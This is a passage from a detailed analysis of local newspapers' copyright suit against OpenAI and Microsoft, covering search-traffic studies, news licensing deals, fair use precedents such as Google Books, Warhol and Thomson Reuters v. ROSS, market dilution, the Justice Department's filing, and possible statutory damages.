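Shi and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared households that had started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell by about 39 percent of their earlier level after 20 to 30 weeks. But households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time.

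The second test avoids that problem by using a date OpenAI chose, 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. Among people who already used ChatGPT without an account, conventional searching did not change detectably overall, but it fell by 36 percent in households that had previously searched relatively little. Some evidence also suggests that the lost visits were mostly to software tools and shopping brands, which would weaken the newspapers' case.

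These figures may understate the effect today. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, which is probably far more than it handled during the study. None of this research measures Copilot separately.

#### What happened to large newspapers

The timing of newspapers' losses also points more towards Google. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied traffic to 30 newspaper sites. Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and May 2024, direct visits to the sites fell moderately, while visits from search engines held steady. Both fell after Google introduced its summaries. But Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024, so the summaries may not explain the whole drop.

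These newspapers are much bigger than the plaintiffs' papers. The smallest had about 448,000 visits a day, while the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* has just over 700,000 users a month.

Zhao and Berman also found that newspapers lost about 7 percent of their weekly visits in the six weeks after they blocked AI companies' crawlers. The estimate was similar but less certain when they counted only human readers, and for smaller publishers. If the estimate is right, appearing in AI answers may have brought newspapers some readers, which the publishers do not mention. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that publishers could simply have opted out of retrieval, but doing so may have lost them readers.

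The same research gives little support to the claim about journalists. Editorial jobs made up a larger share of newspapers' job advertisements after ChatGPT's launch. This doesn't show what happened to pay or resignations at a weekly with six employees, but the publishers offer no evidence on those either.

### Local newspapers were shrinking long before ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020. Employment in their newsrooms fell by more than half between 2008 and 2020. Classified advertising had moved to free websites, and Google and Facebook had taken much of the rest.

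The publishers acknowledge that local journalism was already in a "fragile economic environment", which makes AI's effect harder to isolate. For example, if a paper had been losing 8 percent of its advertising revenue every year and lost 10 percent in 2025, at most 2 points of that drop would be new. The paper would still have to separate ChatGPT's share of those 2 points from Google's, and from the effects of a factory closing in town.

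A loss that *The New York Times* could easily absorb might close a paper with three employees. America's Newspapers, a trade association, asked the court on 30 October to consider what the older cases mean for local papers, according to Editor and Publisher's *America's Newspapers files amicus brief in OpenAI and Microsoft copyright litigation*. For evidence of harm, the publishers could compare visits to their websites before and after ChatGPT Search opened to everyone, or compare stories that chatbots often summarize with stories they rarely summarize.

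### Who gets paid, and for what

AI companies buy two kinds of licence from publishers. A training licence lets the company use articles to build a model. A display or access licence lets it fetch current articles and show summaries or extracts in its answers. Many agreements include both, and most prices are secret. The details below come from Press Gazette, except those about the Apple and Microsoft programmes.

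| Buyer and seller | Date | Reported price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Associated Press | July 2023 | Not disclosed | Training on the agency's archive since 1985 |
| OpenAI and Axel Springer, owner of *Politico* | December 2023 | Not disclosed | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT, including of paywalled articles |
| OpenAI and News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal* | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Use of its articles in OpenAI's models |
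| OpenAI and *The Washington Post* | April 2025 | Not disclosed | Summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT |
| Amazon and *The New York Times* | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Pilot announced February 2026 | By use | Articles that Copilot and other products draw on for answers |
| Meta and News Corp | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive articles and new reporting for Meta's AI tools |
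| Apple and more than 20 news organizations | November 2026 | By use, from a fixed pool | Answers from Siri AI |

Nobody has published a reliable price for training alone. The closest figure comes from a 2024 report that OpenAI was offering news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their articles. In the big agreements, AI companies also pay for a well-known name, a supply of fresh news and perhaps some protection from lawsuits, so dividing the price by the number of articles would overstate the value of the text.

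Newer programmes tend to pay by use. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI News Answers* reports that Apple divides a revenue pool among publishers according to how much it uses their articles. Apple had discussed a budget of at least $100 million, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*. The money may matter more to publishers than the links Apple promises. When a reporter asked Siri AI for the weekend's news, none of its top three stories had a link (*Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, Scire, 2026).

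The growth of these deals is some evidence against the third harm the publishers allege. If free copying deterred buyers, one would expect fewer agreements, but there have been more every year since 2023. The deals do support the claim about lost licence fees, because they show that AI companies will pay for news when they want it badly enough or fear a lawsuit. Rijo points out that the coming fair use ruling will help determine whether they have to pay.

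The publishers overlook this evidence in their complaint. They describe the 2023 agreement with the Associated Press only as a deal in which OpenAI licensed its models to the news agency, and leave out that OpenAI also bought the right to train on the agency's archive.

### Have any of the 35 publishers had an offer?

The publishers do not say whether they asked OpenAI or Microsoft for a licence or received an offer, or whether any has an agreement with another AI company. Some sell articles to other media companies, museums and libraries.

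None of the 35 is named in the published deals, though some could still have small agreements. ProRata, a start-up that shares half its revenue from AI answers with the publishers it draws on, says it has signed up more than 500 publications, but only some of their names are public. Members of the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, can also opt in to agreements with ProRata and Bria, another AI company.

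Some local newspapers are paid through deals signed by their parent chains. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Hearst covers more than 40 newspapers. USA Today Co. has sold its local papers' work to Perplexity, Meta and Apple, and helped Microsoft design its marketplace. USA Today Co. later sued OpenAI but not Microsoft. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* quotes a speaker as saying that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI has signed at least ten deals in the United States, but AI companies clearly prefer large publishers. The legal fees for negotiating with a three-person newspaper could exceed what its articles are worth to an AI company.

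Microsoft's marketplace is supposed to solve that problem. Publishers set their own terms, and AI companies pay according to how they use the articles. Microsoft Advertising's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) promises to include "publishers of all sizes". It also concedes that the old arrangement, in which websites let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors, "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world". But the marketplace was still a pilot in February, and the publishers Microsoft named were large. It also pays only for the use of articles in AI answers, not for past training. Apple likewise says it will add regional publishers later.

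OpenAI and Microsoft have also given money to local journalism without buying articles. In 2023 OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organizations. The next year the two companies put $10 million into a programme that paid for AI specialists in newsrooms. *Newsday* and *The Seattle Times*, which later sued both companies, were among the first five recipients. In 2025 OpenAI funded four new local newsrooms for Axios, a national company that competes for local readers.

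### What would a small newspaper earn?

*The Rye Record*'s website supplied 118,855 of the roughly 156 billion tokens in C4, one of the public datasets that the publishers' consultant searched.

If OpenAI set aside $1 billion a year for everyone whose text it trained on and divided the money in proportion to tokens supplied, *The Rye Record* would receive about $760 a year (118,855 ÷ 156 billion × $1 billion), which would not cover a year of copyright registration fees. The $1 billion would be about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the rate in the complaint, $2 billion a month.

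Amazon pays *The New York Times* the equivalent of 20 to 25 cents a year for each of the paper's 100 million tokens in C4. At that rate, *The Rye Record* would earn at least $24,000 a year.

| Publisher | Tokens in C4 | Yearly share of a $1 billion pool | Yearly payment at the *Times* rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rye Record* | 118,855 | $760 | $24,000 to $30,000 |
| The five registration publishers | 7.6 million | $49,000 | $1.5 million to $1.9 million |
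| The Ogden Newspapers | 71.0 million | $455,000 | $14 million to $18 million |
| All the publishers | 129.2 million | $830,000 | $26 million to $32 million |

Both methods assume that C4 reflects each newspaper's share of OpenAI's training data and that every token is equally valuable. The size of the pool is a guess, and the second method assumes that a weekly could bargain as effectively as the *Times*.

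The *Times* rate is almost certainly too high for ordinary web text. If OpenAI paid it for all 156 billion tokens, it would owe at least $31 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue as given in the complaint. The pool is closer to what a general system of training payments could afford, and would pay the nearly 400 outlets an average of about $2,100 a year each.

Payment by use might suit local newspapers better than payment by their share of the world's text, because *The Rye Record*, for example, may be the only source for a question about a Rye school budget. But few people ask a chatbot about any one small town, so the paper's income would depend on how much the AI company paid for each answer.

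## Would the fair use defence defeat the infringement claims?

Fair use is a strong defence to the claims about training and a weaker one to the claims about retrieval. Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, and the New York appeals court's leading decision on mass copying also helps OpenAI. But that court has not decided whether training generative AI is fair use, and Judge Sidney Stein was still considering the question in early December 2026. There is less precedent on retrieval, and courts in New York have tended to rule against companies that copied news to sell it in a new form.

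Only the five registration publishers have infringement claims that fair use could defeat. The judge weighs the four fair use factors together instead of counting how many favour each side. The first factor (the purpose of the use) and the fourth (its effect on the market) usually decide the case.

### The decisions Stein has to follow

Stein is bound by the Supreme Court and by the federal appeals court in New York. Five of their decisions matter most here.

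| Decision | What the defendant did | Outcome | Main lesson for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) | A researcher at an oil company photocopied eight journal articles for his files | Not fair use | Lost licence fees count if there is a workable way to buy a licence |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), or *Google Books* | Google scanned millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets | Fair use | Copying whole works can be fair if the public sees very little of them |
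| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | A service recorded television news and let clients search it and watch clips of up to ten minutes | Not fair use | A useful search tool can still take too much of the owner's market |
| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023, Supreme Court) | Andy Warhol's foundation licensed his portrait of Prince, made from a photograph, to a magazine | First factor favoured the photographer | New meaning is not enough if both works serve the same purpose |
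| *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) | A non-profit scanned printed books and lent out the digital copies | Not fair use | The defendant has to show that it did not harm the market |

Courts call a use transformative if it has a new purpose or character. Before *Warhol*, defendants could often win the first factor by showing that they had given the original new meaning. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court focused on the Andy Warhol Foundation's specific use of the picture, licensing it to a magazine as an illustration of Prince. The photographer licensed her work for the same purpose, so the foundation needed a good reason for copying hers in particular, and it had none. The Court also said that judges should examine each use separately, so OpenAI could win on training and lose on retrieval.

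*Google Books* and *Hachette* differ mostly in what users received. Google's users could find out which books mentioned a subject and read a few lines, while the Internet Archive's users could borrow and read the whole book. Even so, Judge Pierre Leval wrote that Google's project "tests the boundaries of fair use".

OpenAI's September brief against the news plaintiffs relies on *Google Books* throughout and does not cite *Texaco*, *TVEyes* or *Hachette*, although it leaves the general principles to a companion brief against the book authors.

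### What courts have ruled about AI training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use and described the technology as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The authors who sued had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot gave users copies of their books. Alsup compared their fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce more writers. He held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion.

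Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for the AI company. But he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because no pupil can produce endless competing works in seconds. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful for that reason. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of harm from competing works.

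Lawyers describe this decision in nearly opposite ways. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) counts it as the second ruling that training is fair use. In a slide, the law professor Contreras (2026) summarizes it as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. Sag is right about the holding. Chhabria's warning was not needed to decide the case, so it is not precedent even in California. But it gives better-prepared plaintiffs an opening, which *The New York Times* has taken. According to Axios, the newspaper argues that both California cases differ from its own because the plaintiffs in them did not show that AI outputs competed with their work.

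The third decision went against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, against a start-up called ROSS Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The facts come from Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*:

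1. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a court opinion.
2. A contractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 memos for ROSS.
3. ROSS trained a search tool on the memos.
4. The tool answered users' questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright.

ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw's, and some law firms switched. The court saw "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which a would-be competitor had copied for a very similar purpose.

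*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. OpenAI does have one good reason to worry, because ROSS lost even though its tool never showed anyone a headnote, which gave it a version of the argument that worked for Google.

OpenAI can point to several differences from the ROSS case. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted before the hearing that the ROSS system was not generative and competed more directly with the work it copied. ChatGPT can also write cover letters and debug programs, and OpenAI did not build it to replace newspapers such as the *Concord Monitor*. The ruling does not bind Stein either, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was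 wrong about fair use and wrong to protect the headnotes at all.

The same appeals court had been more favourable to copying in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, decided in April 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes that case, in which a website republished technical standards that governments had written into their building codes. The court held that this was probably fair use, even though the copying was verbatim, because the website's purpose was to tell people what the law is and the standards' owner had not proved that the website took over the market for the standards.

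### Do the companies use articles for a new purpose?

#### Training

OpenAI argues that reporters write to engage human readers, whereas it used the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. Microsoft told Stein in the authors' case that training is an "exceedingly transformative way to use written works", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). In its October reply to the newspapers' own motion, OpenAI again called training transformative and said that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)).

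The news plaintiffs answer that the companies copied articles to deliver news to readers, which is what newspapers do. They also cite *Warhol* to argue that the companies had no justification for copying news, since the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need it to develop general abilities, according to PayAuthors.

The first argument treats training a model and using it to deliver news as a single step, but a trained model can do many other things. The second argument is more interesting, but Google did not need any particular book either. Its search engine was useful because it covered so many books, and OpenAI can make the same argument about a model trained on text of every kind.

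The second argument would also be awkward for the local publishers, who call their own journalism "essential" to the companies' growth.

Under the first factor, courts also consider whether a use is commercial, as OpenAI's is. But the appeals court gave little weight to Google being a profitable company, because its use was so different from selling books.

The first factor should therefore favour OpenAI on training. The main risk is memorization, because if a model could readily supply whole articles, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had used them only to learn about language. In his brief, Sag proposes judging memorization by what a model produces under realistic conditions. That test would favour OpenAI on the published figures.

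#### Retrieval

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's browsing feature an interactive research tool that extracts facts and writes an original response with links. It compares this to *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which an appeals court let a game maker copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Those games competed with Sega's, but the only Sega code in them was code that copyright did not protect.

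The comparison is fair when an answer contains only facts. But answering questions serves a purpose much closer to a newspaper's than training does, because readers use both chatbots and newspapers to find out what happened. The news plaintiffs quote Microsoft's lawyer, who described chatbots as "actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning links (MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026)).

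The same Manhattan court decided a similar case, *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, in 2013. Meltwater, a media monitoring company, crawled news websites and sent its customers excerpts from Associated Press stories that matched their search terms. The judge held that this was not fair use, because Meltwater was mostly supplying news and not helping people find it. OpenAI's brief discusses the case only in its separate argument about implied licences. OpenAI's best argument for distinguishing the case is that Meltwater sent verbatim excerpts, while ChatGPT is supposed to use its own words.

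The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also distinguished the two uses in a brief supporting neither side, arguing that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, Rijo reported. Wikimedia has no subscriptions to protect, so its view is less predictable than most others Stein has received.

### Does it matter that local news is factual?

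The second factor makes it easier to defend copying factual works than creative ones. OpenAI says many articles in the older cases have little or no protection, citing sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. Local papers print plenty of similar material, such as box scores and meeting notices, but they also publish columns, reviews and features, whose value depends more on the writing.

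The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favours the defence, but probably not by much. In *Google Books*, Judge Leval said this factor had rarely played a significant part in fair use cases, and that nobody could seriously argue that news reports are free to copy and redistribute because they are factual. In *Texaco*, the factor favoured Texaco because the copied articles were factual, but Texaco still lost. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the district court found that the factor favoured Ross, which had copied Westlaw's dry summaries of legal points, but it also rejected Ross's fair use defence.

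The factual nature of news matters far more under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the work's market, because a newspaper cannot claim the loss of readers who only wanted its facts as copyright harm.

### How much did the companies take?

The companies allegedly copied whole articles for training, which would normally count against them. But the appeals court in *Google Books* accepted the copying of entire books because the search engine could not work without it, and focused instead on how much of each book the public could see. Both California judges reasoned similarly about AI training.

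OpenAI claims to do better than Google on that test. When the news plaintiffs' experts extracted text from an article, they got less than 4.4 percent of it on average, compared with the 16 percent of a book that the authors' experts obtained from Google. But Google also permanently blocked part of every page and the whole of one page in ten, so searches could never reveal a complete book. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for articles, but that does not make the text impossible to obtain.

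For retrieval, the amount used depends on the answer. OpenAI limits how many words an answer takes from one source, but this protects a short local story less than a long article. One hundred words would be 1 percent of a 10,000-word magazine feature and 25 percent of a 400-word report on a school budget.

Under the third factor, Microsoft would struggle to defend Copilot's reproduction of an entire *Chicago Tribune* article, whatever the court decides about retrieval in general.

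### Have the companies harmed the market for news?

The fourth factor is the use's effect on the market for the copyrighted work and on the work's value. A judge must also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Only harm from the use of protected expression counts. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Cleary Gottlieb expects New York's precedents to lead Stein towards the classic form of harm, in which the new use gives the public a substitute for that expression.

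OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the news plaintiffs' websites. OpenAI adds that *The New York Times* has passed 12 million subscribers and that the plaintiffs' experts criticized Goldfarb's work without doing their own analysis. It also asks how training on old articles could hurt sales of today's paper.

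Much of the newspapers' evidence is redacted. According to PPC Land, it includes Microsoft records showing that people clicked through to the plaintiffs' sites less often from Copilot than from an ordinary Bing search. The newspapers also cite figures from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showing that in June 2025 Google crawled 18 pages for each visitor it sent back, while OpenAI crawled 1,500. These figures show how little traffic OpenAI returns, but not how much it takes away, since OpenAI also crawls pages for training and most of those crawls don't replace a reader's visit.

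The burden of proof could help the local publishers. In *Hachette*, the appeals court required the Internet Archive to show that its lending had not harmed the market, and found its experts' evidence inadequate. Goldfarb had too little data to run his study of individual users for the Center for Investigative Reporting or The Intercept, so he had to rely on their overall traffic. There would presumably be even less data on readers of the *Santa Fe New Mexican*. If nobody can measure ChatGPT's effect on a small newspaper, the lack of evidence may count against OpenAI.

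#### Do lost licence fees count?

If AI companies would otherwise have paid for articles, copying them for free costs newspapers the fees, but this reasoning can be circular. A company that makes fair use of an article owes nothing for it, so the newspaper has lost a fee only if the use was unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide.

In *Texaco*, the appeals court agreed that a copyright owner cannot count every fee it might have charged, and limited the harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying met that test because publishers had set up a clearing house through which companies could pay. But in later cases, including *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the court held that owners cannot claim lost fees for transformative uses.

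The answer depends largely on the first factor. If training is highly transformative, the newspapers probably cannot count lost licensing fees for training as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both ruled that way. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the ROSS case, did count the harm to a potential market for AI training data, but he had not found the use transformative.

*TVEyes* complicates the rule. The appeals court thought the search service for television clips was somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost revenue, because customers were clearly willing to pay for the clips. The news plaintiffs can argue that AI companies are also willing to pay for news, since they have signed more news licences every year since 2023.

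Sag replies that AI companies often make such deals to get access to material or avoid lawsuits, so the deals do not prove that there is a market for the right to train. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) also argues that collective licensing cannot handle the billions of works that go into a leading model, while accepting that it can handle millions, as it does for music.

The first reply is stronger, because many of the deals cover more than training. OpenAI has been able to license news, which weakens the second reply, even if it could never license the whole web. A court would still have to explain why newspaper owners should be paid when the owners of other sites, such as cooking blogs, should not.

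This argument is harder for local newspapers to make, because none of the 35 publishers is known to have received an offer for training rights. Their case for lost fees is stronger for retrieval. Microsoft has promised to open its pay-by-use marketplace to small publishers, which is some evidence of a market that is "likely to be developed".

#### Does "market dilution" count?

Market dilution is the theory that a model harms writers by producing large amounts of text that competes with theirs, even if none of it copies their sentences. Chhabria raised it in *Kadrey*, and the US Copyright Office had supported it in a report on AI training the month before.

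The news plaintiffs apply the theory to fake local news. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles at OpenAI's published prices would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. They describe Prism News, a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-generated publications posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites. They also quote Chhabria's remark that the market for news may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition, PPC Land reported.

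This evidence fits the local publishers better than it fits *The New York Times*. An advertiser in a small town might well buy space on a cheaply made imitation of the local paper, and the paper has few other advertisers.

The legal objections are serious, though. Copyright does not protect anyone from competition itself. A new newspaper that hired its own reporters could put the *Concord Monitor* out of business without infringing its copyrights, and Sag and the US government both argue that new AI-written text is no different if it copies no protected expression. Sag adds in his brief that copyright gives rights in individual works, so it is poorly suited to addressing harm to a whole industry. For example, a registered story about a 2019 council meeting does not lose value when an AI writes about a different meeting in 2026.

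It is also hard to blame the flood of fake local news on copying from the five registration publishers, because a model trained without their articles could generate it just as cheaply. The newspapers can answer that, under the fourth factor, courts consider the effect of widespread copying. If no AI company could train on news without permission, models might imitate it less well, but someone would have to test that.

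No appeals court in New York has accepted the dilution theory, and the news plaintiffs have less support for it since Stein struck out an expert report on the subject. Dilution is probably the newspapers' best chance of getting a different result on training from the California rulings, but Stein would have to go further than any court has in a holding.

### How much weight does the government's support carry?

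On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement urging Stein to hold that training is fair use. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* says this appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in an AI training case.

The department agrees with OpenAI that training is transformative, and devotes much of its argument to disputing Chhabria's theory of dilution. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argues that, on Chhabria's reasoning, she might have owed Hemingway something whenever her later books competed with his (IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026)). The example shows why influence alone should not create liability, but it does not address Chhabria's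 point about scale, because Didion wrote only a few books a decade.

The rest of the filing is about policy. The department says paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also predicts that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the money would go disproportionately to established media companies with large archives.

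Stein does not have to defer to the department's filing. The government is not a party, and its position on dilution conflicts with the Copyright Office's. The filing also surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. For the local publishers, the filing's most useful feature is its limited scope. The department addressed only training, and left open how a company acquires and stores its data and what happens when an output reproduces protected text.

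Outside groups have filed briefs on both sides, though the number of briefs has no legal significance. OpenAI has publicized 20 submissions in its favour, including the government's and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The News/Media Alliance supports the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix. In *Majority of ... Amicus Briefs Support Plaintiff Copyright Owners*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Harfield (2026) counted 52 briefs and found that most backed the copyright owners.

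### Could paywalls change the answer on training?

The publishers allege that crawlers copied articles from behind paywalls. That could weaken the fair use defence, because Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's pirated library separately from its training and ruled that the training did not excuse the piracy. A newspaper could argue that taking a subscribers-only article without paying is a similar wrong, and that it clearly lost a sale.

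Even Sag, who thinks training is fair use, says that lawful access may be relevant to the fourth factor in some circumstances. He would consider how the text was acquired as part of the market harm, whereas Judge Alsup treated the acquisition as a separate use.

The publishers have not yet given a court much support for this argument, since they do not explain how the crawlers got past the paywalls. The loss might also be tiny, perhaps the price of one subscription for each newspaper. But the argument does not depend on dilution or on a market for training licences, so Stein would have to accept less than he would for either of the other two.

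### Why retrieval is different for a local newspaper

A local story is worth most on the day it appears, and to a small number of people. If chatbot answers led 59 subscribers to cancel the *Mountain Home News*, the paper would lose 5 percent of its circulation of 1,170. *The New York Times* would have to lose 600,000 subscribers to lose the same share. In *Google Books*, the appeals court said that a few lost sales are not enough and that the effect on the market must be "meaningful or significant". A small newspaper could reach that level with far fewer lost sales than a national one.

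The same decision contains OpenAI's best answer. Leval imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The author loses a sale but has no legal complaint, because copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI says this reasoning fully covers browsing, so subscriptions that a newspaper loses because ChatGPT passed on its facts do not count against fair use.

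That is right about facts, and it removes much of the harm the publishers complain about. But Google also switched off snippets for dictionaries and cookbooks, because a few lines of those can be all a reader wants. A short news story is more like a recipe than a biography in this respect. If an answer includes the reporter's phrasing and follows the order of the story, it substitutes for the article's expression as well as its facts.

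In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the New York appeals court ruled on a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business news articles. OpenAI cites the decision for the rule that facts are free to use. But the newspaper publisher won most of the case, because many of the abstracts followed its articles too closely and the court rejected the fair use defence.

The registration publishers have no comparable example from ChatGPT or Copilot. Without one, Judge Stein would have evidence only that a system fetched a page and told a user some facts, and fair use would probably protect OpenAI and Microsoft. A few close paraphrases would make the defence much harder to sustain.

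## What could the publishers win, and how far back can they claim?

The publishers do not say how much money they want. In theory they could win hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for the removal of copyright management information (CMI) rather than for copying. The actual amount depends on how a court counts newspaper articles, when the five registration publishers registered them, and what OpenAI and Microsoft knew. A three-year time limit could also bar the claims over the 2019 and 2020 datasets, for which the publishers have their best evidence.

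### What the publishers ask for

Richner Communications and the other publishers ask for damages, the defendants' profits, legal costs and a permanent injunction, which is a court order to stop the conduct.

| Remedy | Infringement (five registration publishers) | Removal of CMI (all 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if wilful | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
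| Actual damages and profits | Available instead of statutory damages | Available instead of statutory damages |
| Legal fees | At the court's discretion, if the owner registered in time | At the court's discretion, without registration |
| Injunction | Against further infringement | Against further removal |
| Removal of articles from models and training sets | Requested for registered works | Not requested |

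A court can award statutory damages without proof of loss. The copyright owner can choose them at any time before final judgment, according to *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*. They suit these publishers, who have not put a figure on any loss.

Either side can have a jury set the amount under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998). In that case, a judge had awarded $8.8 million against a television station owner. The owner won the right to a jury, which then awarded about $31.7 million.

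Actual damages would probably be much smaller. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a designer to seek a fair licence fee for eyewear shown in an advertisement. But it did not let him base a claim for profits on the company's total revenue, because most of that revenue was unrelated to his design. The registration publishers supplied about 0.005 percent of the text in the public dataset C4. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be about $1.2 million a year, before expenses.

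The court could also order the publishers to pay the legal fees of a defendant that wins. That is unlikely, because judges give substantial weight to whether the losing side had a reasonable case, and similar claims have survived motions to dismiss.

### How much is a copied newspaper worth?

The owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it, according to the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, published by GovInfo. An article that OpenAI copied for GPT-2 and again for GPT-3 would earn one award. Defendants who infringe jointly share that award, while those who infringe separately each owe their own, according to the same notes. OpenAI and Microsoft might together owe one award for a training copy, and Microsoft might owe another if Copilot reproduced the article.

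The largest uncertainty is whether a "work" is an article or a whole issue of the newspaper. Suppose, hypothetically, that a daily paper registered 30 issues with 50 articles each, and OpenAI copied all of them:

| What counts as one work | Number of works | Minimum | Maximum if not wilful | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue | 30 | $22,500 | $900,000 | $4.5 million |
| Each article | 1,500 | $1.125 million | $45 million | $225 million |

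Under the law, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. The New York appeals court applied that rule to music in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc* (Wood, 2010). Two songwriters had released two albums of ten songs each, and a distributor sold digital copies without permission. The songwriters wanted 40 awards, one against each of two infringers for each song. They got four, totaling $2,400, because they had issued the songs as albums. It made no difference that customers could buy the songs separately from the distributor, or that each song might have its own copyright.

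A printed newspaper resembles an album, but the registration publishers also post their articles online, normally each on its own page, and the crawlers copied those pages. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same appeals court allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually. That gives the publishers a good argument for a separate award for each article. OpenAI could answer that a newspaper's website is a compilation too.

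The dispute matters less if OpenAI copied only a few articles from each issue. For ten articles from ten different issues, the publishers would receive ten awards under either method.

The registration publishers' text in C4 amounts to about 9,500 articles of 600 words each. If OpenAI copied that many registered articles and each counted as a work, the range would be about $7.1 million to $1.4 billion. The C4 count is a rough guide to how many registered articles OpenAI copied, so the range could be lower or higher.

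#### Why the registration date matters

Section 412 of the Copyright Act bars statutory damages and legal fees if the infringement began before the owner registered the work. Klemchuk's *What are Different Types of Copyright Infringement Damages?* notes an exception for works registered within three months of publication.

Suppose the *Concord Monitor* published a story in March 2018 and OpenAI copied it in 2019. If the paper registered the story in May 2018, it could claim statutory damages. If it registered in 2021, it could claim only its actual losses and the defendants' profits from that copying.

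A publisher that registered an article late might not recover statutory damages even for copying that happened after registration. In *Troll v. Uneeda Doll* (2007), the federal appeals court in New York said that an owner cannot recover them if the later infringement continues a series that began before registration. OpenAI could argue that reusing an article from GPT-3's training data in a later model is part of such a series.

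The publishers put the details of their registrations in exhibits and give no dates for them in the body of the complaint. Those dates could matter more than the number of articles. The other 30 publishers could register old articles now, but that would not entitle them to statutory damages for copying that began years ago.

### The larger sum is for missing bylines

Section 412 does not apply to CMI claims, so all 35 publishers can seek statutory damages for them. If a court found 200,000 violations, the minimum award would be $500 million and the maximum $5 billion.

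Even a very small paper could receive a substantial sum. *The Rye Record* has about 150 articles' worth of text in C4, for which the minimum award would be about $370,000. Oddly, the minimum for removing a byline is more than three times the minimum for copying a registered article.

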